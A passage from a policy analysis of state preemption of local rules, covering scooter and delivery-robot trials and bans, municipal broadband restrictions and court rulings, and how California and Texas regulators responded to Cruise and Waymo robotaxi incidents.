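Each of these estimates is at least five times its standard error, a measure of how much an estimate could vary by chance, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The Midtown estimate adds a little over three minutes to a 13.4-mile drive, the county's average commute. The researchers valued the lost time at $3.5 million to $10.5 million a year, many times the $455,600 in permit fees that Atlanta had collected by April 2019.

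To check that the pattern was not just a feature of late summer, they also ran the same calculation on the same neighbourhoods for a similar period a year earlier, when there was no ban, and found no effect. They also found no effect when they set the start of the ban two weeks early. The delay was worst in the first five days, at up to 0.8 minutes per mile, then shrank and settled at about 0.25 after five weeks.

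It is believable that the ban slowed evening traffic, since 42 percent of scooter users in a city survey said they would otherwise have gone by car, but the size of the effect is harder to accept. Atlanta's scooters and electric bikes made a little over 4 million trips a year, or about 11,000 a day. Even if a fifth of those came after 9 p.m. and 42 percent of them switched to cars, the ban would have added about 920 car trips a night, or 130 an hour over its seven hours. The ban covered nearly 137 square miles, so that is about one extra car trip per square mile per hour. The trips would have clustered in places like Midtown, but it is still hard to see how they slowed evening traffic by 10 percent. When Uber and Lyft left Austin, daytime traffic there sped up by only 2.3 percent.

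Uber's evening data are also a problem because they start at 7 p.m. and so include two hours in which scooters were still running. That should make the measured effect smaller than the true one, but it means that something other than the ban may have slowed travel in the early evening. The study's biggest gap is that it did not measure injuries, which were the reason for the ban, so a council could use it to assess some of the ban's drawbacks but not its benefits.

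Atlanta also produced its comparison without banning scooters altogether. The contrast was between different hours and neighbourhoods, and scooters ran during the day on both sides of the boundary. A city with no power to ban scooters could still have passed a night-time rule, unless a court held that stopping them for seven hours a night amounted to a ban.

### Chicago lets in delivery robots

Chicago's council approved a trial of sidewalk delivery robots in 2022. Grocery Dive reported that companies would receive two-year permits and two city departments would run the trial. According to McDevitt's *License and Consumer Protection committee to consider renewal of permit*, Coco Robotics started in 2024, and its permit came back to a council committee for renewal in 2025. Serve Robotics followed in September 2025. By March 2026, the two companies had about 100 robots on the North and West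 sides. People always monitor Coco's robots remotely, while Serve's mostly drive themselves.

Josh Robertson, a Lincoln Park resident, liked the robots until his family had to move aside for one. He started a petition to pause the trial, which had just over 800 signatures when CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program* reported on it. By 20 March 2026 it had about 3,700, according to WBEZ's *Inside the debate behind Chicago's food delivery robots* (2026). Robertson wanted the city to publish data on safety and accessibility, hold a hearing on jobs and then write clear rules, but he was not asking for a permanent ban.

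In early 2026, Coco and Serve asked to expand their delivery robots across the whole 1st Ward. Its alderman, Daniel La Spata, held a public meeting and surveyed residents, and 83.7 percent of those who answered strongly disagreed with the plan. He refused the expansion but let Coco keep its existing area east of Wood Street, according to Hoodline's *Chicago Alderman Blocks Delivery Robot Expansion After Backlash* (2026). People who dislike robots were probably more likely to answer, so the survey is a poor measure of the ward's opinion, even though La Spata acted on it.

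The trial revealed faults that laboratory testing might have missed. Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025) reported that robots got stuck in the snow and that Serve planned to fit snow tyres. In March 2026 a Serve robot and a Coco robot crashed into bus shelters within days of each other. Coco told Government Technology that its crash was the first of its kind in more than a million miles of deliveries. In September several Coco robots left their station at once, rerouted together and blocked a sidewalk. According to ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026), the company blamed a deployment error and said it had cleared the robots within minutes and changed its routing software.

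The robots lose their permission after May 2027 unless the council approves them. Opponents can therefore end the trial by keeping the companies from winning a majority.

Under the strict definition, Chicago has a rule that varies, since robots may work in some wards and not others. It also has a possible comparison in the 1st Ward, where Wood Street divides blocks with Coco's robots from blocks without them. But it lacks an outcome that the public can see. The companies send the city monthly reports, but Robertson was still asking for the data in March. Residents have listed hundreds of incidents, but nobody knows how many robot trips passed without one, so the list can't be used to work out how often problems happen.

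### Knoxville's ban and the Tennessee law

Knoxville's council voted unanimously in April 2024 to advance a ban on delivery robots. Clemens lists Knoxville, along with Jackson, Wyoming, among the smaller places that have banned them outright.

At the time, Tennessee's robot law gave cities little clear power over the robots except to ban them, which made Knoxville more likely to choose a ban. Knoxville could not have confidently copied Chicago's permits and ward limits, because a company could have argued that the state had given the city no power to set them.

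The 2026 state law that added a power to regulate does not appear to undo Knoxville's ban. Clemens reported that the bill gave the robots all the rights of pedestrians or bicycles, so a company might argue that a citywide ban takes those rights away. That argument is weak because the same law still lets local governments prohibit the robots. A company would do better to question whether Knoxville's council made the public safety finding that the law requires.

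Under the new law, Knoxville can keep its ban or replace it with a small trial near the university or downtown, on conditions the city writes. The legislature made such a trial possible by adding to the city's powers, without having to take away its power to refuse.

### Do bans deprive regulators of data?

Clemens, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that regulators cannot learn enough about robots by keeping them out. He accepts that too many robots could injure people or crowd sidewalks. But he thinks academic research on the subject is already strong, and that states now need data from real use and should revise their rules as the data come in.

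China is his model. By his account, the two countries used delivery robots about equally in 2018, but by 2024 China was well ahead in sales and in the share of businesses using them. Beijing set up a 225-square-kilometre pilot zone for automated vehicles and deliveries. By 2025, robots in one city in Shanxi, a province the Chinese government ranks low in science and technology, averaged 2,500 deliveries a day at half the cost of human labour.

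The snow, the bus shelters and the September jam in Chicago all support him. No one can find out how the robots behave in a crowd until some city allows them, and Knoxville has learned nothing similar from its ban.

But permission alone produces little data. Pennsylvania passed a law allowing delivery robots in 2020, and Kiwibot tested its robots in Pittsburgh the next year. They made four deliveries to customers and 972 simulated ones, according to Supply Chain Dive. Cracked sidewalks and overgrown trees stopped the robots, and the company decided not to launch there. In Detroit, Kiwibot made 12 customer deliveries. The cities learned about their sidewalks from these trials but almost nothing about crowding.

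Where many delivery robots operate, the records are often poor. NJDOT BPRC, New Jersey's resource centre on walking and cycling, found that most delivery trials do not appear to store and share data about sidewalks, even though companies mention such data when they propose a trial. It also lists inconsistent incident reporting among the gaps researchers have found. In October 2025 an Uber Eats robot hit a cyclist in Jersey City, causing a concussion and a broken clavicle. The robot seemed to be leaving the scene until a bystander stopped it. If a robot can leave the scene of a collision, a city that relies on voluntary reports will miss some injuries.

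The data a city gets therefore depend less on whether it allows a technology than on what it asks for when it does. In Washington, DC, for example, the District Department of Transportation based its permit conditions for robots on the results of a trial that ended in 2018. Culver City, California, approved a one-year trial on 10 August 2026, to run under agreements with the companies, according to Culver City Crossroads' *City Approves Pilot Program for Delivery Robots* (2026).

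Beijing's zone is also an awkward example for an argument against local refusals, because a pilot zone requires someone with the authority to keep robots inside it. If a national rule opened every sidewalk at once, American regulators would have no areas without robots to compare against.

### Which of these trials would the clause have allowed?

The answers below assume a permit-but-not-prohibit clause that does not define prohibition. They apply the Texas oil-well test of whether a prudent operator could still run the business. They are estimates, since no court has ruled on any of these measures under such a clause.

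| Local measure | Allowed under the clause? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's removal of scooters, June to October 2018 | Unclear | No company could operate, but only while the city chose permit holders |
| San Francisco's two permits with caps of 625 | Probably | Twelve companies applied on those terms |
| Boulder's halt to licences for 16 months | Probably not | No company could operate, and there was no early end date |
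| Scooter trials in Portland and Chicago | Yes, while they ran | The service continued under conditions |
| Atlanta's night-time ban | Probably | Scooters ran for 17 hours a day |
| The 1st Ward's refusal of more robots | Probably | The robots kept working in other areas |
| Expiry of Chicago's robot trial in 2027 | No, if the robots became illegal | The service would end everywhere |
| Knoxville's ban on robots | No | It is a complete prohibition |

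San Francisco's caps would have survived under an Illinois-style clause, partly because so many firms wanted the permits, which is strong evidence that a prudent operator could work within the caps. Under the FCC's test for phone companies, the ten companies denied permits would probably win by arguing that the city had shut them out. But an Illinois-style clause protects the use of the technology, not each company's right to sell it.

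A law's wording on regulation matters as much as its wording on bans. Pennsylvania's robot law bars cities from adding their own licences but lets them impose restrictions where robots are a safety hazard, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Philadelphia therefore could not run a trial like Chicago's, which depends on a city permit. Ben Waxman, a state legislator who wants to slow the robots down, argues that they are a hazard because they share sidewalks with strollers and wheelchairs. If sharing a sidewalk is enough to make robots a hazard, the exception would cover nearly every busy sidewalk in Philadelphia. Otherwise, the city would have to wait for evidence of harm, and it could not require companies to share data as a condition of a licence.

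A good clause would let a city run better experiments than most of these. Chicago could pick 20 similar neighbourhoods, randomly choose ten to have robots for the first six months, open the other ten afterwards, and require companies to report every collision and trip. Random selection would remove the worst weakness of ordinary comparisons, which is that robots operate where companies expect to make money and residents don't object. Since robots would eventually work in all 20 neighbourhoods, the rule would only restrict where and when they operate, and a prudent operator could plan for it.

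Under the clause, if the ten neighbourhoods with robots turned out to have far more injured pedestrians, Chicago could order lower speeds, fewer robots or wider gaps between them, but it could not ban the robots. Companies would therefore have less reason to prevent injuries. Boulder's scooter company had that reason, because the city could end its trial if accidents increased.

A legislature could keep most of what local trials and bans teach by letting a city refuse a service for a fixed period, say 18 months, or after the city publishes findings from a trial. Iowa's robot law already lets cities close certain roads and paths if they can show a hazard, and a similar test could apply to a whole city. Callander and Harstad's model supports running local trials first and adopting a common state rule later. Tennessee and Texas did the reverse in 2017, ending local rules on automated vehicles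 before any robotaxi had carried a paying passenger in either state.

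## Municipal broadband: permission on terms few cities can meet

Tennessee lets a city sell internet service only if the city owns an electric utility. Knoxville owns one, and by 2024 it was building what would be the country's largest city-owned network, according to *The State of State Preemption* (Gonsalves, 2024).

Municipal broadband is internet service that a local government builds, owns or runs. In the earlier cases, cities tried to set the terms on which Uber and the scooter companies could enter. Here the state sets the terms for a city that wants to enter a market. The laws in this section restrict what a city may do as a business, unlike permit-but-not-prohibit clauses, which protect companies from cities. But many of them resemble an effective prohibition, because they allow the service on conditions that few cities can meet.

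### The conditions

In 2016, six states required a city to win a referendum before offering broadband, according to Campus Technology's *Laws Prohibit or Restrict Municipal Broadband Networks in 20-Plus States* (2016). Minnesota's requirement was especially hard to meet. Under the law described in American City & County's *Bans on local telecom service are upheld*, 65 percent of voters had to approve before a local government could sell telecommunications services, so a proposal with 60 percent support would fail. The city also has to campaign before it has any satisfied customers, while the existing cable company can spend money to oppose the plan.

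Florida requires a city to produce a plan showing that revenues will exceed running costs and debt payments within four years. A city that borrowed $30 million over 20 years at 4 percent to reach 12,000 homes would owe $2.2 million a year. If it earned $440 a year from each subscriber after running costs, it would need about 5,000 subscribers, or 42 percent of the homes, by the fourth year. Chattanooga, Tennessee, whose municipal network is among the most admired, had signed up about 37 percent of its electricity customers some five years after it started selling to households. Alabama makes starting a network even harder by barring cities from using local taxes for start-up costs.

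Several states also restrict what a city can charge. In North Carolina, South Carolina, Louisiana and Wisconsin, a city must count costs that only a private company would pay, such as taxes, when it sets its price. If a city could cover its own costs at $50 a month and a private company would owe another $12, the city may have to charge $62. Supporters say this stops cities from undercutting companies unfairly. Critics call the extra sums phantom costs. According to the Local Solutions Support Center's *Barriers to Municipal Broadband*, the statutes tend to define these costs poorly, so a competitor can sue over whatever figure the city chooses.

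Limits on territory can raise a network's cost per customer by spreading its fixed costs over fewer people. If central equipment and staff cost $1 million a year, that is $200 for each of 5,000 customers but $100 for each of 10,000. Alabama's limits keep the city of Opelika from selling to the surrounding region, so it cannot spread its costs over customers there, and they cannot buy its service.

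In Montana, a city may generally offer advanced service only where no private company does. Gonsalves notes that a company could block the city by serving a few addresses at an exorbitant price. Pennsylvania requires a city to first ask the local telephone company for the speeds it wants. If the company agrees within two months to provide them, it has 14 months from the request to do so, and the city cannot object that the service will be too expensive or will miss some homes. Michigan's condition is milder. A city must invite bids and may build only if fewer than three qualified private companies respond.

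Nebraska sets hardly any conditions and instead bars every public body except public power suppliers from selling broadband, even wholesale. Lincoln, the state capital, got around this by leasing out conduit, the pipes that cables run through. Utah allows cities to sell broadband wholesale but effectively prevents them from selling it retail, so most of its city networks carry the services of private companies.

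### How many states restrict city networks

The Local Solutions Support Center, which opposes state preemption, sorts 21 states into three categories by how much freedom they leave cities. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, an advocacy group for locally owned networks, counted 16 restrictive states in October 2024.

| Category | What it means | States on the Center's map | Also on the Institute's list |
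|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Few or no cities can invest | Arkansas, Louisiana, Nebraska, Nevada, North Carolina, Pennsylvania, South Carolina, Tennessee | 7 (all but Arkansas) |
| Significant | Building is difficult, or whole business models are illegal | Alabama, Florida, Minnesota, Missouri, Montana, Texas, Utah, Virginia, Washington | 7 (all but Minnesota and Washington) |
| Moderate | Barriers exist, but cities have found ways through | Colorado, Iowa, Michigan, Wisconsin | 2 (Michigan and Wisconsin) |

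The two lists differ mainly because the map is out of date. Arkansas and Washington loosened their laws in 2021, after the pandemic had moved work and school online. Colorado followed in 2023 and Minnesota in 2024. Iowa is the only other state on the map that is missing from the Institute's list. In late 2026, Community Networks, the Institute's broadband project, still pointed readers to the list of 16.

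Totals vary with what counts as a restriction. BroadbandNow's *Defining Municipal Broadband Roadblocks* gives 25 states for 2019, while the Institute counted 19 that year. In Community Networks' *Preemption Detente*, the Institute objected that calling every such law a roadblock could discourage cities from building networks where the law allows it.

A state's category can also mislead. The Center's map lists Tennessee among the severe states, but its notes limit that label to cities without public electricity. Chattanooga and Knoxville, which have public electricity, have built large networks under the same law that keeps other towns from doing so.

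### The Supreme Court and "any entity"

Cities first looked to federal law for help. Section 253 of the Telecommunications Act, the source of the FCC's test for indirect bans, protects "any entity" that wants to provide telecommunications service, and that seems to include cities. In 1997, Missouri forbade its cities to sell such services, and the cities asked the FCC to override the ban. The FCC refused, though it criticised Missouri's policy. A federal appeals court then ruled for the cities, but the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the state, 8 to 1, in *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004).

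Justice David Souter's majority opinion compared cities with private companies. If federal law overrides a state's limit on cigarette advertising, a cigarette seller can advertise because it already has the legal power and the money. A city may have neither. Suppose a state authorises its cities to run only water and electricity services. If the FCC struck down that limit, a city would still have no law letting it sell telephone service, since "freedom is not authority". In a neighbouring state with home rule, the same order would open the market to cities. The effect of federal law would then depend on how each state had happened to word its grants of power.

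Souter also saw a "one-way ratchet", in which a state that had let its cities offer broadband could never withdraw that permission, because the law doing so would itself be a prohibition.

The Court gave a second reason, which decided the later case. Under *Gregory v. Ashcroft* (1991), courts do not read a federal statute as interfering between a state and its subdivisions unless Congress has made that intention unmistakably clear. The phrase "any entity" was not clear enough, because it could mean any private entity. Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas relied on this reason alone, because they thought awkward consequences were not a good enough ground for interpreting a statute.

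Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, found it implausible that Congress had overlooked publicly owned electric utilities, since the country had more than 2,000 of them and Congress had heard testimony about their potential as competitors. He read section 253 as stopping states from taking away a power their cities already had, but not as requiring any state to grant new powers or money. That reading handles the example of the water and electricity city well, though it handles the ratchet less well, because Stevens would have let a state withdraw the power in general terms but not by naming telecommunications. The majority replied that this distinction ignored the statute's reference to laws that have "the effect of prohibiting".

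### Chattanooga and Wilson

In 2014, two cities that already ran networks asked the FCC to use another section of the same Act, Section 706, to override their states' laws. Section 706 directs the FCC to speed up the spread of broadband by "removing barriers to infrastructure investment".

Chattanooga's electric utility, EPB, offered very fast fibre service to 170,000 homes and businesses across 600 square miles. Residents just outside that area, many with poor internet service or none, had repeatedly asked to join. Tennessee's 1999 law allowed a city to provide internet service only "within its service area", and EPB asked the FCC to strike those four words.

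North Carolina's 2011 law set a longer list of conditions. It exempted Wilson's existing network, Greenlight, but only if the city stayed within its limits. A new entrant had to hold hearings and a special election, invite private companies to propose partnerships, charge customers for costs it did not have, and avoid subsidising the network from other city services. The FCC estimated that a city could need about 27 months to complete these steps before launching a project. According to Gonsalves, no new municipal network has opened in the state since the law took effect.

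The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2015) granted Chattanooga's petition and most of Wilson's, by a 3–2 vote. It described North Carolina's conditions as "a series of costly hoops" that together blocked entry. It found that, in response to the city networks, Comcast stopped raising prices in Chattanooga and then cut them, and Time Warner held prices steady in Wilson while raising them elsewhere.

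To get around *Nixon*, the FCC distinguished two kinds of state law. It accepted that a state might withhold the power to offer broadband. But it argued that once a state had authorised its cities to provide the service, the FCC could override rules about where they sold it and at what price, because those rules were communications policy. Ajit Pai, a commissioner who dissented, thought the distinction artificial. *FCC Preemption of State Restrictions on Government-owned Broadband Networks*, a Federalist Society article published before the courts ruled, quotes his argument that a condition is effectively a prohibition for anyone who does not meet it.

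The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed in August 2016 in *State of North Carolina v. FCC*. Judge John Rogers wrote that no federal rule required EPB or Wilson to expand, and that the FCC's order only moved that choice from the state to the city. He compared a state to a board of directors, which generally makes its company's decisions. The court held that Congress could not give those decisions to cities without a clear statement, and that section 706 was no clearer than section 253. Under the FCC's view, a state could ban city networks outright but could not restrict them in steps, which the court found at least as odd as the results that had worried Souter.

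The court said its ruling was limited and did not question the benefits of the two networks. Judge Helene White dissented in part. She agreed that territory limits and elections concern how a state organises its government. But she thought the rule on imputed costs was purely commercial regulation, which the FCC could override.

The majority's reasoning seems legally correct, and a win for the FCC might not have lasted. A legislature that could no longer limit its cities' networks could still have banned new ones, which *Nixon* allows. But the ruling also means that federal law lets states set conditions for city networks that it would not let cities set for private companies. If a city made a private phone company wait 27 months, win an election and charge customers for costs it didn't have, the FCC would almost certainly call that an effective prohibition under section 253.

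Pai's argument would help a robotaxi company as much as it helped Tennessee. Tennessee may ban city networks, so it does not matter whether its conditions amount to a ban, but it matters a great deal for a city that a permit-but-not-prohibit clause bars from banning robotaxis. However, his argument is too broad, because under it a city could not even require a robotaxi company to register.

### Do the restrictions reduce coverage?

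The best-known estimate comes from Whitacre and Gallardo's *State broadband policy* (2020). They followed US counties from 2012 to 2018 and measured the percentage of residents who could buy service with speeds of at least 25 megabits per second for downloads and 3 for uploads. They took each state's policies from a Pew Charitable Trusts database and controlled for income, education and other influences on coverage.

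The analysis used a statistical method called system GMM, which accounts for how heavily this year's coverage depends on last year's. The method also uses earlier values of the data to reduce the risk of mistaking effect for cause, since poor coverage may itself lead a state to change its policies.

Broadband coverage was up to 3.1 percent higher in states that did not restrict municipal and cooperative networks, according to Community Networks. States with a broadband fund had up to 2 percent more coverage. States with no restrictions and a full-time broadband office had more competition overall, but not in rural areas.

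The study classifies each state's law only as restrictive or not. Whitacre acknowledged in an interview that this classification cannot show the effect of stronger or weaker laws, and the restrictions ranged from fairly minor in California to extreme in North Carolina. If the laws lowered coverage by 6 points in half the restrictive states and had no effect in the other half, the study would report an average loss of about 3 points, which would be wrong for all of them. That average is of little help to a legislature deciding whether to drop a feasibility study requirement but keep a referendum requirement.

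Whitacre and Gallardo also wrongly coded Tennessee as having dropped its restrictions in 2018. Though it affects one state in one year, such an error could have a disproportionate effect, because the laws in Missouri, Tennessee and North Carolina all predate 2012 and the data don't allow a comparison of coverage before and after them. The FCC coverage data they used are also known to overstate availability. The finding is good evidence that the restrictions do not improve coverage, but weaker evidence of how much they reduce it.

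Other policies may matter as much. SRDC (2023), a rural development centre at Mississippi State University, describes research on two Iowa policies from 2015, one to install conduit whenever crews dig up a road and one to speed up permits. Together they raised fibre availability by 2.4 to 6.6 percentage points.

### Do city networks pay for themselves?

Opponents of municipal broadband worry most about debt. Burlington, Vermont, took $17 million from the city's cash pool for its network without permission from city officials or taxpayers. Provo, Utah, spent about $40 million on a network and then sold it to Google for $1, leaving taxpayers with the start-up costs.

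Yoo, Lambert and Pfenninger, in *Municipal Fiber in the United States*, used cities' official reports to study 15 municipal fibre projects that operated from 2010 through 2019. None brought in enough cash to stay solvent in the short run without outside money or debt relief, and 13 were not on track to become solvent in the long run either.

In *Government-Owned Broadband Networks Are Not Competing on a Level Playing Field*, Scherer (2024) studied 20 networks for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that also favours faster deployment of delivery robots. He concluded that governments usually lack the experience and scale to match private providers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *ITIF Report Draws Fire Over Claims Against Public Networks*, he also conceded that 20 networks were too few to represent the sector, which has about 400.

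In Community Networks' *‘Innovation’ Think Tank Pushes Lazy Smear Of Community Broadband*, the Institute for Local Self-Reliance criticized the small sample. But the evidence on performance from supporters of municipal broadband is no broader. Community Networks' *Municipal Broadband Leaves Big National ISPs in the Dust, Report Finds* describes an analysis by the speed-testing company Ookla, which found that city networks were faster than their private rivals in 2025. The analysis covered 14 providers, including some of the largest, and did not look at finances.

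In an earlier study, published in 2017, Yoo and Pfenninger found that Greenlight had lost $2.8 million over five years and questioned whether it would stay solvent. New America's *Christopher Yoo’s Municipal Broadband Report Misleads on Viability* replied that Greenlight's cash flow had already turned positive by 2013. Greenlight's manager said it was on track to repay its $29.7 million loan. A network spends most of its money before it has many customers, so cash flow measured from the early years will look bad even for a project that succeeds. That objection is weaker against the later study, which covered ten years and still found 13 projects off track.

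Cash flow also leaves out gains to people who never become customers, such as Comcast's lower prices in Chattanooga. Guttentag (2018), in *A Light in Digital Darkness*, puts the cost of Chattanooga's network and electric grid upgrade at $330 million, of which a federal grant paid $111 million. Few other cities could expect so large a grant. Guttentag also cites an estimate of $865 million in benefits, but EPB commissioned the study that produced it.

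The financial evidence justifies some of the states' conditions much better than others. Provo's voters would have benefited from an honest feasibility study and a chance to reject the loan. A limit on territory does not prevent a loss like Provo's and may make one more likely, because it leaves fewer customers to pay off the debt. Pennsylvania requires a city to ask the telephone company first, which protects the company whether or not the city's plan is sound.

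### Colorado's opt-out votes

Colorado restricted municipal broadband but let the voters of each city or county opt out. More than 120 communities did so before the legislature repealed the vote requirement in 2023. Gonsalves describes the results as overwhelming but gives no margins. Colorado has more than 330 municipalities and counties, so most never opted out, and officials probably held votes where they expected to win.

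The votes restored a power but did not commit a city to building anything. Longmont, which lost its fracking ban in court in 2016, did build a network. When Community Networks reported on it, the network had 28,000 subscribers in a city with about 47,000 homes and businesses, and the city expected to repay the construction bond by 2029.

Colorado's condition was relatively easy to meet, since a city had to win a vote but did not have to count imaginary costs or get a competitor's permission. The Local Solutions Support Center therefore rates it moderate and notes that communities developed a playbook for winning. The condition still slowed municipal broadband for several years, because each town had to hold its own election to regain the power, even after voters in other towns had approved it.

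### When a city wants to run the service itself

State laws on automated vehicles have mostly dealt with cities that want to refuse or regulate a company's service. The clauses in Illinois and Tennessee and the Texas law limit local rules, not services that cities provide. A city might also want to run driverless shuttles itself, on routes that no company finds profitable. In a state that follows Dillon's rule, it would first need a state law authorizing the service. Robotaxi companies could also ask a legislature for the protection that cable companies got, arguing similarly that the city would be competing with companies whose use of the streets it manages and that taxpayers would cover its losses.

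A city that had lost the power to refuse robotaxis would then also lose its main alternative, which is to offer a competing service. Chattanooga could get its residents lower prices without keeping Comcast out because it could offer them its own broadband service. A city that can neither refuse a robotaxi company nor compete with it has to rely on whatever rules the state lets it write.

But running a robotaxi service would be harder than running a fibre network. Chattanooga already had an electric grid and customers to connect. No city has its own automated driving system, so a city would have to buy one, perhaps from a company it was competing with. Utah's wholesale networks may be the better model. A city could build charging depots and pick-up bays, lease them to every robotaxi company on the same terms, and require trip data from those that use them. In Texas, which has full preemption,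 a company could argue that such a lease amounted to regulation.

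## Who can stop an automated vehicle service after an incident

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. No city in California or Texas could have given a similar order for its own streets, because cities in both states have lost the power to regulate automated vehicles as well as the power to ban them. A city under a permit-but-not-prohibit clause could still respond to an incident in some ways that Austin and San Francisco cannot.

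### The steps of a safety response

After an incident, somebody has to notice what went wrong, report it to a body that can act, decide whether the service may continue unchanged, order a change, check that the fix works, and allow the service to return. In California, four kinds of body share these steps.

| Step | City | State DMV | Federal regulator (NHTSA) | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Fire crews, police, transit staff | Seldom directly | Seldom directly | Car cameras and remote staff |
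| Report | May write to the state | Receives reports | Receives crash reports | Must report crashes |
| Decide | Only for an emergency in progress | For the whole service | For safety defects | For its own cars |
| Order | Clear an area for a time | Restrict, suspend or revoke a permit | Recall | Pause its own service |
| Check the fix | No | Yes | After the company has designed it | Yes |
| Allow return | No | Yes | Has no permit to restore | Yes, after a voluntary pause |

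A recall requires a company to repair a defect, but NHTSA does not license robotaxi services, so it cannot suspend a company's licence while the company works on the repair.

The closest a California city comes to a stop order is an "emergency geofencing message", which state law lets a fire chief or police officer send to a company from July 2026. The message names an area, and the company has two minutes to tell its fleet to leave or avoid it, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026). The DMV may restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars break the rule, according to Sierra Daily News. But the message doesn't stop the service outside the named area, and the official has to state how long the order will last. The law also defines an emergency as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence", which covers a burning building but probably not a software fault that the city has known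 about for months.

A company can end a stop order, unlike a permanent ban, by showing that it has fixed the problem that led to the order. The DMV's freeway order, for example, will end when Waymo shows that it has corrected the fault. A council that bans robotaxis to protect taxi drivers' jobs would have no reason to lift the ban if the software improved. A stop order can become a ban in practice if nobody sets a condition that the company can meet, or if nobody has to rule on the company's evidence by a particular date.

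### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

San Francisco officials objected to robotaxis well before the crash that ended Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary. In January 2023, the county's transportation authority asked the state's Public Utilities Commission to refuse Waymo permission to run a commercial service throughout the city. On 10 August, the commission allowed Waymo and Cruise to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the investigation, and the company agreed.

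On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then drove on with her underneath it. Cruise showed the DMV a video of the crash, but the DMV later found out that the company had stopped the video just after the first impact, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 915* (2024), a staff analysis of a bill on local control. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. Two days later, Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country.

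The response to the crash went wrong at the reporting step. Police and fire crews reached the woman within minutes, so the city knew about the injury, but the company held the recording of the car's movement after it first stopped. If San Francisco had been able to suspend the service, it might have acted on the injury alone. Otherwise it would have waited for the video, so the power to stop a service is much less useful without a right to the evidence.

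San Francisco would probably have used such a power earlier, in August, to keep the fleet small. The state had been more trusting. The committee's analysis notes that a company obtained a deployment permit partly by certifying that its own cars could obey traffic laws. Cruise had recalled 80 vehicles after a June 2022 crash that injured two people, although the police mostly blamed the other driver. The DMV did not suspend Cruise's permit then, and later approved longer hours and higher speeds.

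Cruise's suspension had no end date, but no regulator permanently banned the company. It did not regain its permits, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. A 2026 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Transportation lists Cruise as having lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human driver. The company's conduct contributed heavily to this outcome, but a rival with a better record could also run out of money while waiting for a regulator to decide.

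### Austin's school buses, 2025

Texas's full preemption law, Senate Bill 2205 of 2017, barred both cities and state agencies from regulating how automated vehicles operate. As a result, for eight years a company could run driverless cars in Texas if the cars could obey traffic law, were insured and met a few other conditions. No public body in the state issued a permit that it could later suspend.

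Waymo began carrying passengers in Austin through Uber's app in March 2025. When school started in August, cameras on the Austin school district's buses recorded Waymo cars driving past buses that had stopped to let children on or off. By 20 November, the district had counted 19 cases. In one, a child who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

The district's lawyer wrote to Waymo that day, asking it to keep its cars off the roads while school buses were running, early in the morning and from 3 to 7 p.m., until it had fixed the software. Those periods added up to about eight hours each school day, or roughly a sixth of the hours in a year. Waymo kept driving and replied that none of the cases had led to a collision and that it had improved the software, though the district said some of the cases had come after an update.

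The district could only ask the company to stop the service, and the city had little more power. No Austin official could order the cars off even one bus route. Police could write tickets, because Texas law treats the owner of the driving system as the vehicle's operator. At $1,250 each, the state maximum for a first offence, 19 tickets would cost $23,750.

The strongest response came from the federal government. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus, and in December it sent the company detailed questions about Austin. Waymo then recalled a little over 3,000 vehicles to update their software. The district continued to report cases after the recall, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes and recommends changes but cannot order them, began its own inquiry.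 The cars kept running during school hours throughout this period.

Texas had already passed a law, Senate Bill 2807, that gave the state power to stop automated vehicle services. The law created the state's permit system and took effect on 1 September 2025. A company must certify that its vehicles can follow traffic law and reach a safe state when the system fails, and must give first responders a plan for dealing with them. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles may restrict, suspend or revoke a company's authorization if its vehicles endanger the public. But the state had to write rules first, and the permit requirement became enforceable only on 28 May 2026, near the end of the school year.

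In November 2025, neither the city nor the state could respond to the district's request by withdrawing a robotaxi company's permission to operate, because neither had granted any. Since May 2026, the district has been able to write to an agency that can act on a complaint. This is an improvement, but the 2025 law kept the ban on local rules and does not give cities or school districts a right to a decision.

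### The freeway order, November 2026

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, some of its cars drove into freeway lanes closed for construction. Waymo stopped its freeway rides, and the DMV imposed restrictions and required corrective action. In June, the company filed a recall report describing more than a dozen such incursions. In late July, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reported that the cars would return within days, with software Waymo had updated to better handle construction and emergency closures.

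About 14 weeks later, on 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which officers weave across the lanes to slow everyone behind them. An officer had to swerve in front of the car, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

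The DMV's order took effect on 11 November, six days after the Burlingame incident. The DMV found that Waymo's driverless freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety", according to a spokesperson quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The order restricted Waymo's permits for both driverless deployment and driverless testing. It did not apply to city streets, where Waymo continued to operate as normal, and the company said it would keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

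The public learned of the order on 17 November. By then or soon afterwards, Waymo had also suspended freeway rides in its other markets to evaluate its performance, according to Long Beach Post's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Those markets were Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California's DMV has no authority. Waymo's cars all run much the same software, so a fault in Burlingame was probably present in Austin too. The California order thus led to a suspension in Austin, where the school district had asked for one a year earlier without success.

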